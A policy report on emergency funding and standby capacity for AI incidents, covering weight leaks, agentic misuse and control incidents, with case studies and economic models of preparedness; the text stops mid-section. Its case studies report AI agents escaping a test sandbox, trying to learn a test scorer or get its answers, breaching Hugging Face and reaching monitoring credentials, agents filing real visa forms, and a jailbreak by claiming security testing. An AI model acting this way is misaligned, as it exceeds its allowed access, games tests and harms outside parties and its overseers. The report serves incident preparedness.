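# Pre-committed emergency funding and standing capacity for AI incidents

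## What is arranged in advance, and for which AI incidents

Pre-committed emergency funding is public money that a government sets aside before a crisis, under rules that specify what will trigger its release. Standing capacity is the staff, equipment and contracts that a government keeps ready whether or not a crisis comes. Governments use both for epidemics, hurricanes, oil spills and cyberattacks, so responders can start within hours.

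Proposals to do the same for artificial intelligence are recent. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) urged the US government to write plans for specific AI emergencies and to name the "triggers" that would activate them. The US AI Action Plan (quoted in Raunak and Cihon, *AI Incident Management*, 2026) calls for agencies to build AI incidents into their existing response doctrine. In Britain, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) justifies new work on the grounds that a major incident involving AI agents could play out "quicker and wider" than the emergencies governments are designed for.

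In this report, an AI incident is an event in which an AI system, its use or its theft causes or nearly causes serious harm.

### Funds, contracts and people on call

A contingency fund is public money that a government sets aside in advance and releases when a stated condition holds. For example, a town council might keep a winter reserve that the roads manager can spend on salt and ploughs once the snow passes a certain depth. The condition or decision that releases the money is called the trigger, which in this case is the snow reaching that depth. The trigger holder is the person with authority to declare that this has happened. After a hard winter, the council has to refill the reserve, which is called replenishment, so that it can pay for the next one.

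Some funds replace human judgment with parametric payouts, which depend on a measured index, such as wind speed, and not on the losses people actually suffered. The money can arrive quickly because nobody has to inspect the damage. The drawback is basis risk, the chance that the payment doesn't match the real loss. For example, a slow storm can flood a town while the wind stays below the level that triggers payment.

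A standby contract is an agreement, signed before a crisis, that requires a supplier to deliver goods or services on call. For example, a landlord might pay a plumber a yearly fee to turn up within four hours when called. For government agencies, LawAI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) recommends "zero-hour" arrangements, which keep AI experts on retainer for rapid activation, and what US officials call indefinite delivery/indefinite quantity contracts. Under the latter, an agency agrees on suppliers and terms in advance, then orders work as needed, without fixing the exact amount at signing. These contracts take a long time to set up, so an agency that starts during a crisis misses most of the benefit.

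Surge staffing briefly expands a response team with people the government has already vetted. Schools use substitute teachers in the same way, checking their backgrounds in the summer and calling them when a teacher falls ill. LawAI prefers this to a large permanent staff for AI emergencies, partly because paying hundreds of specialists private-sector salaries would cost too much, and partly because most people with current knowledge work at the companies building the models. The argument seems sound for rare skills, but it is weaker for the few officials who call in the surge staff, since they must already be in place when an incident begins.

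These instruments differ from ordinary budgets, insurance, emergency legal powers and reporting duties. An agency's ordinary budget pays for work it planned a year or more ahead, so using it for an emergency means stopping something else. Insurance compensates victims for their losses, usually after the event, but does not provide the government with responders. Emergency legal powers let an official give orders, for instance to shut down a dangerous system, but do not fund the staff needed to respond. Having money available also does not give anyone the right to enter a company's data centre. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, separates reporting, which tells an authority that something has happened, from response, which contains and repairs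 it. It warns against assuming that a mandate to report can substitute for the ability to respond.

### Where the time goes

Suppose an agency that has arranged nothing in advance learns that somebody has posted a powerful AI model online without its developer's consent. Its staff work out what they need and send a request up through the department to the finance ministry, or in the United States to the White House budget office. If existing accounts cannot cover the cost, the legislature has to vote to provide the money. Officials then start procurement, in which they describe the work, invite offers, compare them and sign a contract. Emergency rules usually allow shortcuts, but someone still has to find a supplier, agree a price and settle who is liable if the work goes wrong.

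Even the expedited routes for US federal hiring routinely take three to six months, according to LawAI. A recruit who needs to see intelligence material must then wait for a security clearance, which requires a background investigation.

Some of these steps can run at the same time, so the total wait is shorter than the sum of the steps. Others must happen in order, because an official cannot sign a contract without money to honour it, and an analyst cannot read classified evidence without a clearance. A contingency fund removes the need to request and appropriate money during an incident. A standby contract completes most of the procurement in advance, and surge staffing does the same for hiring and clearance. A government that buys only one of these may gain little, because the other delays still hold up the response. An agency with a full fund but no standby contract, for example, still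 has to find a supplier.

### Weights, agents and three kinds of incident

A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training adjusts these numbers until the model produces useful output. *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, from the US research organisation RAND, describes the weights as an AI system's core intellectual property and operational logic. Most people can use a leading model only through its developer's servers, where the developer can refuse or log requests and suspend accounts. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model without those controls and retrain it to weaken its built-in refusals.

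A weight leak is the theft or unauthorised release of such a file. In one LawAI scenario, a hacker collective uses deception to break into a leading laboratory and steal the weights of a model with strong abilities in biological design, which the laboratory was withholding while it built safeguards. The hackers spread the file through dark-web forums and hosting companies that ignore complaints. Intelligence agencies then see early signs that several groups are trying to download and run the model. AI specialists working on the government's response assess how dangerous the model would be if many people had it, choose measures proportionate to that danger, and help other laboratories fix the same security weaknesses.

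AI agents, the other technology at issue, are systems that take in information from their surroundings and act on their own towards a goal someone has given them. A typical agent is a model plus software that gives it tools, such as a web browser or a command line. This description follows *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance from the US standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). NIST contributed through its Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI, formerly CAISI). The agencies write "super intelligence", or SI, where most people would write AI.

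Agentic misuse, meaning people using AI agents to do harm, is already common. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert of 30 November, reports numerous incidents in federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure, in which attackers used ready-made software to have agents automate stages of a break-in. The agency assesses that attacks are now faster and larger in scale, but that attackers use the same techniques and look for the same weaknesses as before. Existing cybersecurity firms therefore know how to respond, but a wave of attacks could bring many victims to the same firms in the same week. A standby contract is little help if the supplier has promised the same analysts to all its clients.

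NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident as one in which one or more AI agents take "significant uninstructed actions that compromise explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures". The operator must have set those limits to define the task or to maintain human oversight. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action. If an agent obeys commands that an attacker hid in a web page, or acts on a secret trigger that a saboteur planted in the model, the agencies treat the action as instructed, so it is not in itself a control incident. They define control incidents by their source, an AI system, and cybersecurity incidents by their target, a computer system or its data. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's network without being told to. A control incident can also happen outside computing, for example when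 an agent moves money or machinery without authority. An event that falls short of a control incident but carried a foreseeable risk of becoming one counts as a near-miss.

The definition's wording matters when funding depends on whether an event counts as a control incident. The NSA (2026) press release on the same guidance uses the phrase "with real-world impacts" to describe control incidents, which it defines as significant actions outside the user's intent. The full definition does not require real-world impacts and covers incidents that affect no outside party. If an agent bypassed its restrictions inside a company's test network and harmed nobody, the incident would clearly qualify under the full definition, but it is doubtful that it would qualify under the press release's wording.

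A harder problem is that responders may not know at first which kind of incident they face. They need forensic work to find out whether anyone instructed the agent, and that work is among the first things the money has to pay for. *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the AI platform Hugging Face announced an autonomous cyberattack in July 2026, and that OpenAI revealed only days later that its own models had carried it out. A fund that paid out only for a confirmed control incident would have paid nothing during those days.

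An incident can also be of more than one type. LawAI imagines an AI espionage agent that has access to its own weights, escapes from a test and copies itself across the internet. This would be a control incident and, in effect, a weight leak. It therefore seems wiser to arrange help according to what responders would need than by type of incident.

### What responders must buy or borrow

The needs are much the same in each case, but the purposes and deadlines differ. The times below are estimates based on how each incident unfolds, not official standards.

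| Need | Weight leak | Agentic misuse | Control incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forensic analysts | Within hours: how the thieves got in, what they took, whether they still have access | Within hours, possibly at many victims at once | Within hours: what the agent did, where it went, whether anyone instructed it |
| Computing power | Within days: tests of what the model lets people do | Within a day or two: analysis of logs too large to read by hand | Within days: reruns of the agent in isolation, to find the cause |
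| Liaison with cloud providers | Within hours: removal of copies, watch for customers running the model | Within hours: suspension of the attackers' servers and accounts | Within hours: search for running copies, and shutdown |
| Legal help | First day: takedown demands, requests to foreign authorities | First days: terms for entering victims' networks and sharing evidence | First day: authority to stop the system, duties to outside victims |
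| Patching of exposed systems | From the first week, for months | Within hours for the weakness in use, longer for the rest | Within days for every system the agent reached |

Computing power is the least familiar item. A government that wants to know what a leaked model can do must either run it, safely isolated, on suitable hardware or take the developer's word. In *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) report that senior officials in a simulated crisis could not judge the risk with confidence because they could not check the model independently. Responders may also need their own model to sort evidence, because commercial models can refuse to process files full of real attack commands. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) documents this problem in an actual response.

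Some of what a response needs cannot be bought once an incident has begun. Saul (2026), who manages the customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, tells organisations to draw up a containment decision tree beforehand, covering what they can isolate without halting their own operations and what would happen if they did nothing. CISA similarly asks organisations to name the people who may carry out preapproved containment steps. Without such preparation, an outside team that arrives within the hour may still have to wait while the victim debates which servers it can switch off.

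### Hours to contain, months to defend

Because a copied file can't be recalled, the response to a leak of model weights has two phases that need different resources. During the containment phase, responders shut the thieves out, ask hosting companies to delete copies and try to limit how many people obtain the weights. This phase lasts hours, or perhaps a day or two if the file spreads slowly. If the thief is a foreign intelligence service that doesn't publish the weights, there may be no copies to take down, and the phase may be over before anyone notices the theft.

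The defensive phase starts from the assumption that hostile people have the model and will keep it. Withdrawing the product or closing accounts no longer helps much, so responders test what the model can do, warn the most likely targets and repair the weaknesses it could find, which takes months. Similarly, officials in exercises run by Shamir and colleagues lost their leverage over the original developer when an equally capable model with openly available weights entered the scenario. Defenders can use strong models too. According to the Cabinet Office, two British pilots with frontier AI have helped find and fix more than a thousand potential vulnerabilities across government systems. Governments can start such work before a leak.

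A control incident can end at containment, which *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) defines as arresting the incident by cutting off the infrastructure the system runs on. The system may survive containment, and responders neutralise it in a later step. Where regaining control is impossible, responders using the same framework turn to resilience, which is close to the defensive phase of a weight leak. Whether they can contain the system or must rely on resilience depends largely on where it is running. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) points out that shutdown is fairly simple while a system stays inside data centres and much more difficult once it has spread to personal computers. In agentic misuse, containment and defence overlap, because each intrusion takes a few hours to contain while patching continues for as long as the attacks do.

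Votes and tenders take too long to help in the containment phase, so its staff, contracts and initial funding must be in place beforehand. The defensive phase will probably cost far more, but if a fund covers the first weeks, a legislature has time to pay for much of it in the usual way.

A government that wants to be ready must therefore decide which instruments fit which incidents. A standby contract, for instance, needs a supplier whom people trust, and CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) reports that critics complain that Anthropic and OpenAI use a few little-known research groups rather than established incident response firms. The government must also decide who releases the money, contracts and staff. The first evidence will often be held by a developer that has reasons to play it down, and *Strengthening Emergency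 Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should set off an emergency response. Acting on thin evidence will sometimes mean paying for false alarms, but waiting for proof may use up the hours in which containment is possible.

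## What AI incidents have demanded of responders so far

The AI incident with the fullest public record began in July 2026, while OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could break into software. Agents running those models got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Both companies have published detailed accounts, so it is possible to check fairly directly whether responders ever had to wait for funds, a contract or people, and so to test the argument for setting money aside in advance.

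### From a missing file to another company's servers

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks, each requiring an agent to find and exploit a software flaw. OpenAI ran it in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, and switched off the safeguards that normally stop its models from doing this kind of work. Agents that were stuck looked for ways to cheat. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident were among the 198 that none of its models had ever solved.

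The first sign came on 12 May, when, according to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, an agent left a note in an internal software store asking other agents for a missing file. Agents gradually came to use the store as a message board. On 26 May they used a flaw in the store to reach the internet, and around that time an internal team noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

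Agent traffic then knocked the store offline on 4 July. The security team opened an incident the next day and had a rebuilt version running about five and a half hours later. But the people in charge of the response didn't know about the message board or understand what it meant. They fixed the flaws they could see. The tests resumed on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet just after midnight UTC on 8 July.

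OpenAI had intended each agent to work alone. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimate that roughly 1,200 of them used the new message board and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The three investigators, from the AI evaluation group METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. Hugging Face thinks they were trying to get the answers.

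On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials that were publicly exposed. Agents obtained the first secrets from a production server at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July and were running their own commands there by 16:07. In under 13 hours they went from controlling one process to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines. An emergency fund that took a day to release money would have released it after that phase was over.

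Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing who was behind it. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) puts the last recorded action at 14:14 UTC on Monday 13 July, after the security team had cut network access. That was about 58 hours after the first theft of secrets, so detection took less time than that. The agents had carried out some 17,600 recorded actions since 9 July. The only customer content they reached was five datasets that appear to relate to the tests, according to Hugging Face's summary, which Schneier reproduces in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

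OpenAI took longer. On 17 July, a day after Hugging Face announced the breach, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. OpenAI's monitoring tool raised the decisive alert on 19 July, because agents were by then attacking OpenAI's internal systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents could read 956 secrets stored there, including credentials for the monitoring tool itself. On 20 July responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, called Hugging Face, and learned that both companies were probably investigating the same event. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

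OpenAI's staff acted quickly once they understood the incident. In the first hours of 20 July they removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created, and during the day they shut down the test and cut the research sandboxes off from the network. Finding every running copy of the models took longer. By 23 July staff had reported the whole model family shut down, but on 29 July OpenAI found and stopped one more version. The search took nine days even though OpenAI owned the models and controlled the machines. It would presumably be harder across several cloud providers.

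### Who did the work, and who paid

At Hugging Face, employees worked around the clock and the company brought in outside forensic specialists, but the work was held up until they found a suitable AI model. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that staff first sent the attack logs to commercial models, whose safeguards blocked the requests. They then switched to GLM-5.2, a model with openly available weights, which they ran on their own computers and which did in hours what would usually take days. The company doesn't say how long the refusals delayed the work, but it advises others to vet a model they can run themselves and have it ready before an incident.

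Hugging Face may also have had too few responders on duty at the weekend. The agents did most of their damage over a weekend, and after the breach the company changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes, "any day of the week". According to noze, several security tools had raised signals, but the company failed to connect them or treat them as urgent enough. Hugging Face doesn't blame thin weekend cover, so the staffing explanation is only a guess based on the remedy it chose. Even if the guess is right, a better on-call rota at a private company would have solved the problem without a government fund.

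OpenAI drew on teams from across the company, as well as outside lawyers and CrowdStrike, a large cybersecurity firm. It also worked with JFrog, the maker of the software store, to fix the flaws the agents had used. OpenAI (2026) said in a 29 July update that it had worked with external advisers since the early days of the response.

The biggest known cost is computing power. OpenAI staff told the Black Hat security conference in August that they had used 3 million GPU hours (one GPU hour is one specialised AI chip running for an hour) to search more than 7 billion log entries. Three infrastructure experts consulted for *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) valued this at between $4 million and $15 million, depending on the chips. OpenAI may not have spent anything extra, because it could have used chips already budgeted for research. A government agency without a large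 stock of AI chips couldn't do that. The estimate suggests that the forensic work on one incident can cost such an agency several million dollars in computing alone.

Hugging Face has not published its costs. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, asked OpenAI to commit $100 million worth of computing power so that the platform's users could build cyber defences. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* stresses that the request was not a lawsuit. OpenAI had not publicly agreed when eWeek published *Hugging Face Seeks OpenAI Agent Traces and $100M*. The figure doesn't measure the damage, because Delangue presented the request as support for future defence rather than a bill for the clean-up.

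The independent investigators cost little by comparison. Three people spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices and charged no fee, though METR (2026) estimates that they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. An outside team that had to pay for that access would have needed money quickly or read far fewer transcripts.

Government played a small part in the response. Hugging Face reported the breach to law enforcement, and Paganini (2026), relaying a Reuters investigation, writes that the FBI knew of it well before OpenAI realised its own agent was responsible. The FBI declined to comment to FOX Business for the article *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*. In the companies' accounts, private staff and contractors contained the breach, and public money played no part.

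### The pause in training

The response also interrupted OpenAI's own work. OpenAI halted training and use of the model most responsible for the breach on 25 July, and locked its weights in restricted storage. On 18 August it announced that it had also paused some other training for two weeks. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, were still on hold at that point. The company expected its new safeguards to add about 20% to the computing cost of some training. Under the new rules, staff who receive an alert must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

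OpenAI had another reason to pause besides the breach. It had separately judged that Astra, an unreleased model that it says played no part in the attack, posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk under its own safety policy. That policy already committed the company to pausing development at that level. This is modest evidence that a condition written in advance can make an organisation act even when doing so harms its interests. However, OpenAI both wrote the condition and decided when Astra had met it.

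OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That may well be true, but the test is easy because the company improved its monitoring methods after studying this incident.

### Incidents that developers found months later

The breach led other developers to search their own records. By 30 July Anthropic had scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The scan missed some transcripts, and in August staff found a fourth case, which dated from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a later search of about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first pass picked out and found nothing else as serious.

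In all four cases, the models were instructed to attack what they were told was a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic argues that the models stayed within a narrow scope, since their only goal was to solve the exercise and in some cases they tried to stop the task. Whether these were control incidents is debatable, because the US agencies' definition requires "uninstructed" actions and the operator had asked for an attack, though not on a real company.

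The UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the British government, had a similar problem when it gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access deliberately switched on. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute published its own report on 4 August. A public body with the skills to help in an AI incident may therefore be the one that has to explain it, which is a reason to have more than one source of expertise on call.

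The visa forms are a milder case. Cross (2026), in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site*, reports that Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department's live website because the practice versions they were supposed to use failed to load. They filed one in May and 19 in August. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) adds that the department had processed none of them when Anthropic's reviewers found them, and that a different model had sent a made-up homicide report to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic told US officials in early October.

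Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of these cases as "minimal", and nothing public contradicts that. Emergency funding would have made little difference here, since the response required only deleting some forms and checking a false tip. But the case shows how long a developer's agents can act on government systems before anyone tells the government. For the first application, the gap was about five months. The White House's AI task force has since called prompt disclosure "not optional".

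### Misuse by people, and stolen weights

Nobody intended the harm in the cases described so far. In the best-known case of deliberate agentic misuse, Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to try to spy on about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The attackers told the model it was doing legitimate security testing. Anthropic estimated that the agent did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at only a few decision points. A small number of the attempted break-ins succeeded.

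Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September and spent ten days working out its extent. During that time it banned accounts, warned the targets and shared what it knew with the authorities. Closing an account is quick and costs a developer almost nothing. Each victim has the more expensive job of finding out what the intruders took and shutting them out. Very little is public about how those victims fared. That gap matters for the design of a fund, because the victims of a campaign like this are the most likely to run short of analysts.

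The 2026 disclosures do not show whether anyone has stolen the weights of a frontier model. The agents took credentials, code and test data from Hugging Face. A theft becomes public only if the developer notices and admits it, and a foreign intelligence service would have no reason to publish what it took. The lack of a reported theft is therefore weak evidence that none has happened. It also leaves planners without response times or costs for the scenario that worries many of them most.

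In February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, a family of language models, to approved researchers, and about a week later somebody posted the weights for anyone to download. Meta sent takedown requests, but copies were already spreading. Containment failed within days, and more money would hardly have changed that. The models were weak by today's standards, so there was little need for the long defensive phase that would follow a leak of a dangerous model. A few months later Meta released the next version openly. The incident supports the view that leaked weights can't be recalled, but it provides almost no evidence of what a long defense against a more dangerous leak would cost.

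### Response times, costs and delays

The times below run from the first known harmful action to the moment when the organisation named in the first column noticed it.

| Case | Time to detection | Responders | Cost borne | Delay from missing money, contracts or staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach, at Hugging Face | Under 58 hours | Own staff, outside forensic specialists | Unknown | None reported for money or contracts; weekend cover possibly thin |
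| Hugging Face breach, at OpenAI | About 190 to 210 hours | Own staff, outside lawyers, CrowdStrike | $4–15 million in computing (estimate) | None reported |
| Unauthorised access in tests, at Anthropic | About seven months for the January 2026 case | Own staff | Unknown | None known |
| Visa applications, at Anthropic | Up to about five months | Own staff; agencies notified | Unknown | None known |
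| Espionage with Claude Code (2025), at Anthropic | Unknown; ten days to map the campaign | Own staff, authorities, victims | Unknown | None known |
| LLaMA leak (2023), at Meta | Short, since the link was public | Own staff | Unknown | None known |

The last column weakens the case for a fund. Neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face attributes any delay to missing money or an unsigned contract, and there is no example of such a delay in the other cases. Most of the lost time came before anyone had asked for help. At OpenAI, people saw the warning signs in May and June and let the work continue. At Anthropic, the evidence was in old transcripts that no one had read. Better monitoring and clearer rules about who must stop a test would have helped both companies more than emergency funding.

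The only shortage Hugging Face describes is of an AI model that would read attack logs, and meeting that need requires a standing arrangement. This could be a vetted model on suitable hardware or an agreement with a developer to relax its safeguards for known responders. Either costs little compared with the $4–15 million spent on OpenAI's search. OpenAI gave Hugging Face access with relaxed safeguards after the breach, through a programme for trusted defenders, but this would have been more useful on 13 July.

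Still, these victims were unusually well equipped. Hugging Face could run a large model on its own machines, and OpenAI could divert millions of GPU hours from research. Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) reports that the same agents also broke into the assets of a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud computing company. Neither company's account covers how that customer coped. A hospital or a small town in its place would have had to find a forensic firm and a way to pay it. So the absence of delay is good evidence against a fund for leading AI companies' responses, but much weaker evidence against one for everybody else.

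### Why the cases are a poor sample

There are only a handful of cases, and the companies involved mostly chose which ones to publish. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, points out that what policymakers learned of the breach depended on voluntary disclosure. Fortune (2026) describes another episode, involving OpenAI agents and a German wiki, that OpenAI apparently decided not to disclose. Outside researchers found signs that employees had probably known about it and shut the agents down. If companies don't disclose some incidents, the published ones can't show how often responders run into trouble.

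Even the independent review of the Hugging Face breach was limited. Wijk and colleagues focused on a single week, and their terms excluded the attack on OpenAI's own systems and OpenAI's investigation. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their text, though they write that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. They also hadn't seen OpenAI's technical report before it came out. Hugging Face's records support parts of the timeline, but OpenAI is the only source for what its own staff knew in May and June and why they didn't act on it.

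The selection of incidents probably makes the response look easier than it would usually be. A company that has contained an incident has a success to report and the logs to describe it. A victim with few staff and poor logs may never learn that an AI agent was involved. A developer preparing to sell shares or release a product also has reasons to describe its own response favorably.

No case so far has been a national catastrophe. None put hospitals or power stations out of action, and none is known to have left hundreds of victims competing for the same few forensic firms. Money and contracts would be most likely to run short under that kind of strain. Evidence about how funds perform under it has to come from epidemics, hurricanes and other emergencies that governments have already had to pay for.

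## What economic theory says about committing money before a crisis

Economists have studied how much money a government should have ready before a crisis, mostly for droughts, storms and epidemics. In *Dull Disasters?* (2016), Daniel Clarke and Stefan Dercon make the general case for committing it early. They argue that three things must be in place before a disaster: a coordinated plan, a fast way of making decisions from evidence, and finance on standby to pay for the plan.

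The usual alternative to committing money in advance is to appeal for it after the event, which Clarke and Dercon compare to holding out a begging bowl. Nobody then knows beforehand who will pay. During the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, most observers expected national governments to respond first and the World Health Organization to step in if they couldn't cope. The WHO lacked the money, and the large donor countries hadn't realised that they would have to step in, so they had no plans ready. When several parties could pay, each also has a reason to wait to see whether another will pay first. Agencies that depend on appeals tend to exaggerate, so donors learn to discount their claims.

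Emergency money does little without a plan for allocating it. Nepal had done some preparedness planning before its earthquake, yet local politicians reportedly took many months to agree how to start allocating the reconstruction money. Clarke and Dercon's favourite model is the *iddir*, an Ethiopian burial society whose members pay a fixed fee and whose families receive a fixed sum when someone dies, so nobody has to ask for help or argue about the amount. This works simply because a death is easy to verify and the society knows in advance what it will pay. A government could also set payment rules before an AI incident, but they would be hard to keep as simple because AI incidents are much harder to define and price.

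### Promises that nobody believes

Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* that a government can choose the best action at every moment and still end up worse off than if it had bound itself in advance. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, and it can make committing money early better than waiting for more information. In one of their examples, it would be best if nobody built on a flood plain, but once houses are there, the government's best choice is to protect them with dams and levees. People foresee this, so they build, and the government pays for the dams.

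In their two-period model, people make a choice, *x*₁, before the government sets a policy, *π*₂. A government that waits until the second period takes *x*₁ as given and considers only the later effects of *π*₂. A government that plans ahead also counts the effect of *π*₂ on *x*₁, because people act on what they expect. The two approaches lead to the same policy only if expectations about *π*₂ don't change *x*₁, or if *x*₁ doesn't affect welfare. Announcing a tough policy isn't enough to solve the problem. As the St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* explains, people who have seen earlier governments rescue flood victims won't believe a promise that there will be no rescue next time.

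Similarly, a government could announce that it won't clean up after an AI developer that neglected security, but the developer knows it will help anyway once someone is using stolen weights against hospitals. Suppliers such as forensic firms may also hesitate to train staff for AI incidents if they fear that the government will later use emergency powers to requisition those staff cheaply. A retainer gives these firms a reason to invest now.

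The economist James Buchanan described a related problem, the Samaritan's dilemma, in 1975. According to ProMarket, an economics magazine, Buchanan imagined a helper who wants the recipient to make an effort but can't bear to watch him suffer. Refusing help would eventually change the recipient's behaviour, but it hurts now, so the helper keeps giving and the recipient has no reason to change. Buchanan doubted that people had the courage to refuse, and saw rules agreed in advance as one solution.

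*Dull Disasters?* recommends such rules to politicians, comparing them to Odysseus having himself tied to the mast. But politicians benefit from not being bound by them. The book cites studies which find that voters reward disaster relief but not preparedness, and that Indian governments spend more on relief in election years. Clarke and Dercon hope that leaders can earn credit by announcing a good plan beforehand. That seems less likely for AI incidents, because few voters have experienced one.

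### Buying help in the middle of a crisis

A buyer who needs help within hours has little bargaining power. Suppose rogue AI agents in a hospital's network do $1 million of harm a day, and only one forensic firm can come today, which would cost the firm $50,000. Any price between $50,000 and $1 million leaves both sides better off than waiting until tomorrow. If they split the gain evenly, the hospital pays $525,000. A month earlier, the hospital could have had several firms bid, and the price of a call-out would have been much closer to $50,000.

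Britain's purchases of protective equipment in 2020 show how expensive late buying can be. The National Audit Office's *The supply of personal protective equipment (PPE) during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2020) reports that 32 billion items were bought between February and July. BBC News' *Covid* (2020) puts the cost at almost £12.5 billion, or about 39 pence an item, compared with about 2 pence in the same months of 2019. Some of that difference reflects a change in the mix of items, but the National Audit Office estimates that higher prices alone cost taxpayers around £10 billion.

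Bargaining power explains only part of that. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the management of PPE contracts* describes an overheated world market in which desperate customers bid against one another. A contract signed in advance would have moved Britain up the queue without increasing the supply of gloves. Similarly, a retainer with an AI forensic firm does little for the country as a whole if it only moves one client ahead of another, but it leaves everybody better prepared if the firm uses the fee to train more analysts.

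Britain's pandemic influenza stockpile held 400 million items in January 2020, only about 1% of what the government went on to buy in those six months.

### How many responders to keep on retainer

A simple rule for the right amount of standby capacity needs two figures. Let *h* be the yearly cost of keeping one responder on retainer, and *s* the cost of lacking one responder in a crisis, including both the extra harm and the higher price of finding someone late. Suppose the agency already has *n* responders. One more costs *h* for certain and saves *s* only if a crisis calls for more than *n*. The agency should therefore keep adding responders until

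chance of needing more than *n* in a year = *h*/*s*.

If a retainer costs $50,000 a year and lacking a responder costs $1 million, then *h*/*s* is 5%. The table applies the rule to an agency with invented but plausible chances of needing help.

| Responders on retainer | Yearly chance of needing more | Expected yearly saving from one more |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | $300,000 |
| 5 | 15% | $150,000 |
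| 10 | 8% | $80,000 |
| 15 | 5% | $50,000 |
| 20 | 3% | $30,000 |

The agency should stop at 15 responders, where one more would save on average exactly what he costs. It would pay $750,000 a year for people it doesn't call at all in seven years out of ten, and it would still run short about one year in twenty. An auditor who looked at only one year would see waste if the year was quiet or negligence if it was bad, even though the agency had chosen correctly given the information it had.

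Electricity planners use the same rule. The UK government's *Reliability Standard Methodology* (2013) puts the cost of one extra kilowatt of generating capacity at £47.18 a year, and the cost to customers of each kilowatt-hour they want but don't get at £16.95. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 2.78 hours of expected shortage a year, and *The Electricity Capacity Regulations 2014* set the standard at 3 hours. The result is an expected number of hours rather than a probability because shortages can happen many times in a year.

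Even for electricity, where engineers have decades of data, the result depends heavily on the inputs. With other plausible costs, the British calculation gives 0.9 to 6.4 hours. Elia (2024), Belgium's grid operator, lists national standards from 0.99 hours in Sweden to 15 in the Czech Republic. Expert advisers to the UK government (2015) criticised the use of a single figure for the cost of a shortage, because the cost depends on how long the shortage lasts, how severe it is and how much warning people get.

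The same criticism applies to *s*. The first missing analyst may leave nobody able to read the logs, while the fifteenth may only slow the work slightly. Nobody has a reliable estimate of *s* for AI incidents. If it could be anywhere from $200,000 to $10 million, the stopping point ranges from a 25% to a 0.5% chance of running short. The rule is still useful because it shows which figures an agency has to defend when it asks for a budget.

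### What a day is worth

The importance of having a responder depends largely on how the harm grows. The value of stopping an incident a day sooner is the harm it would have done that day.

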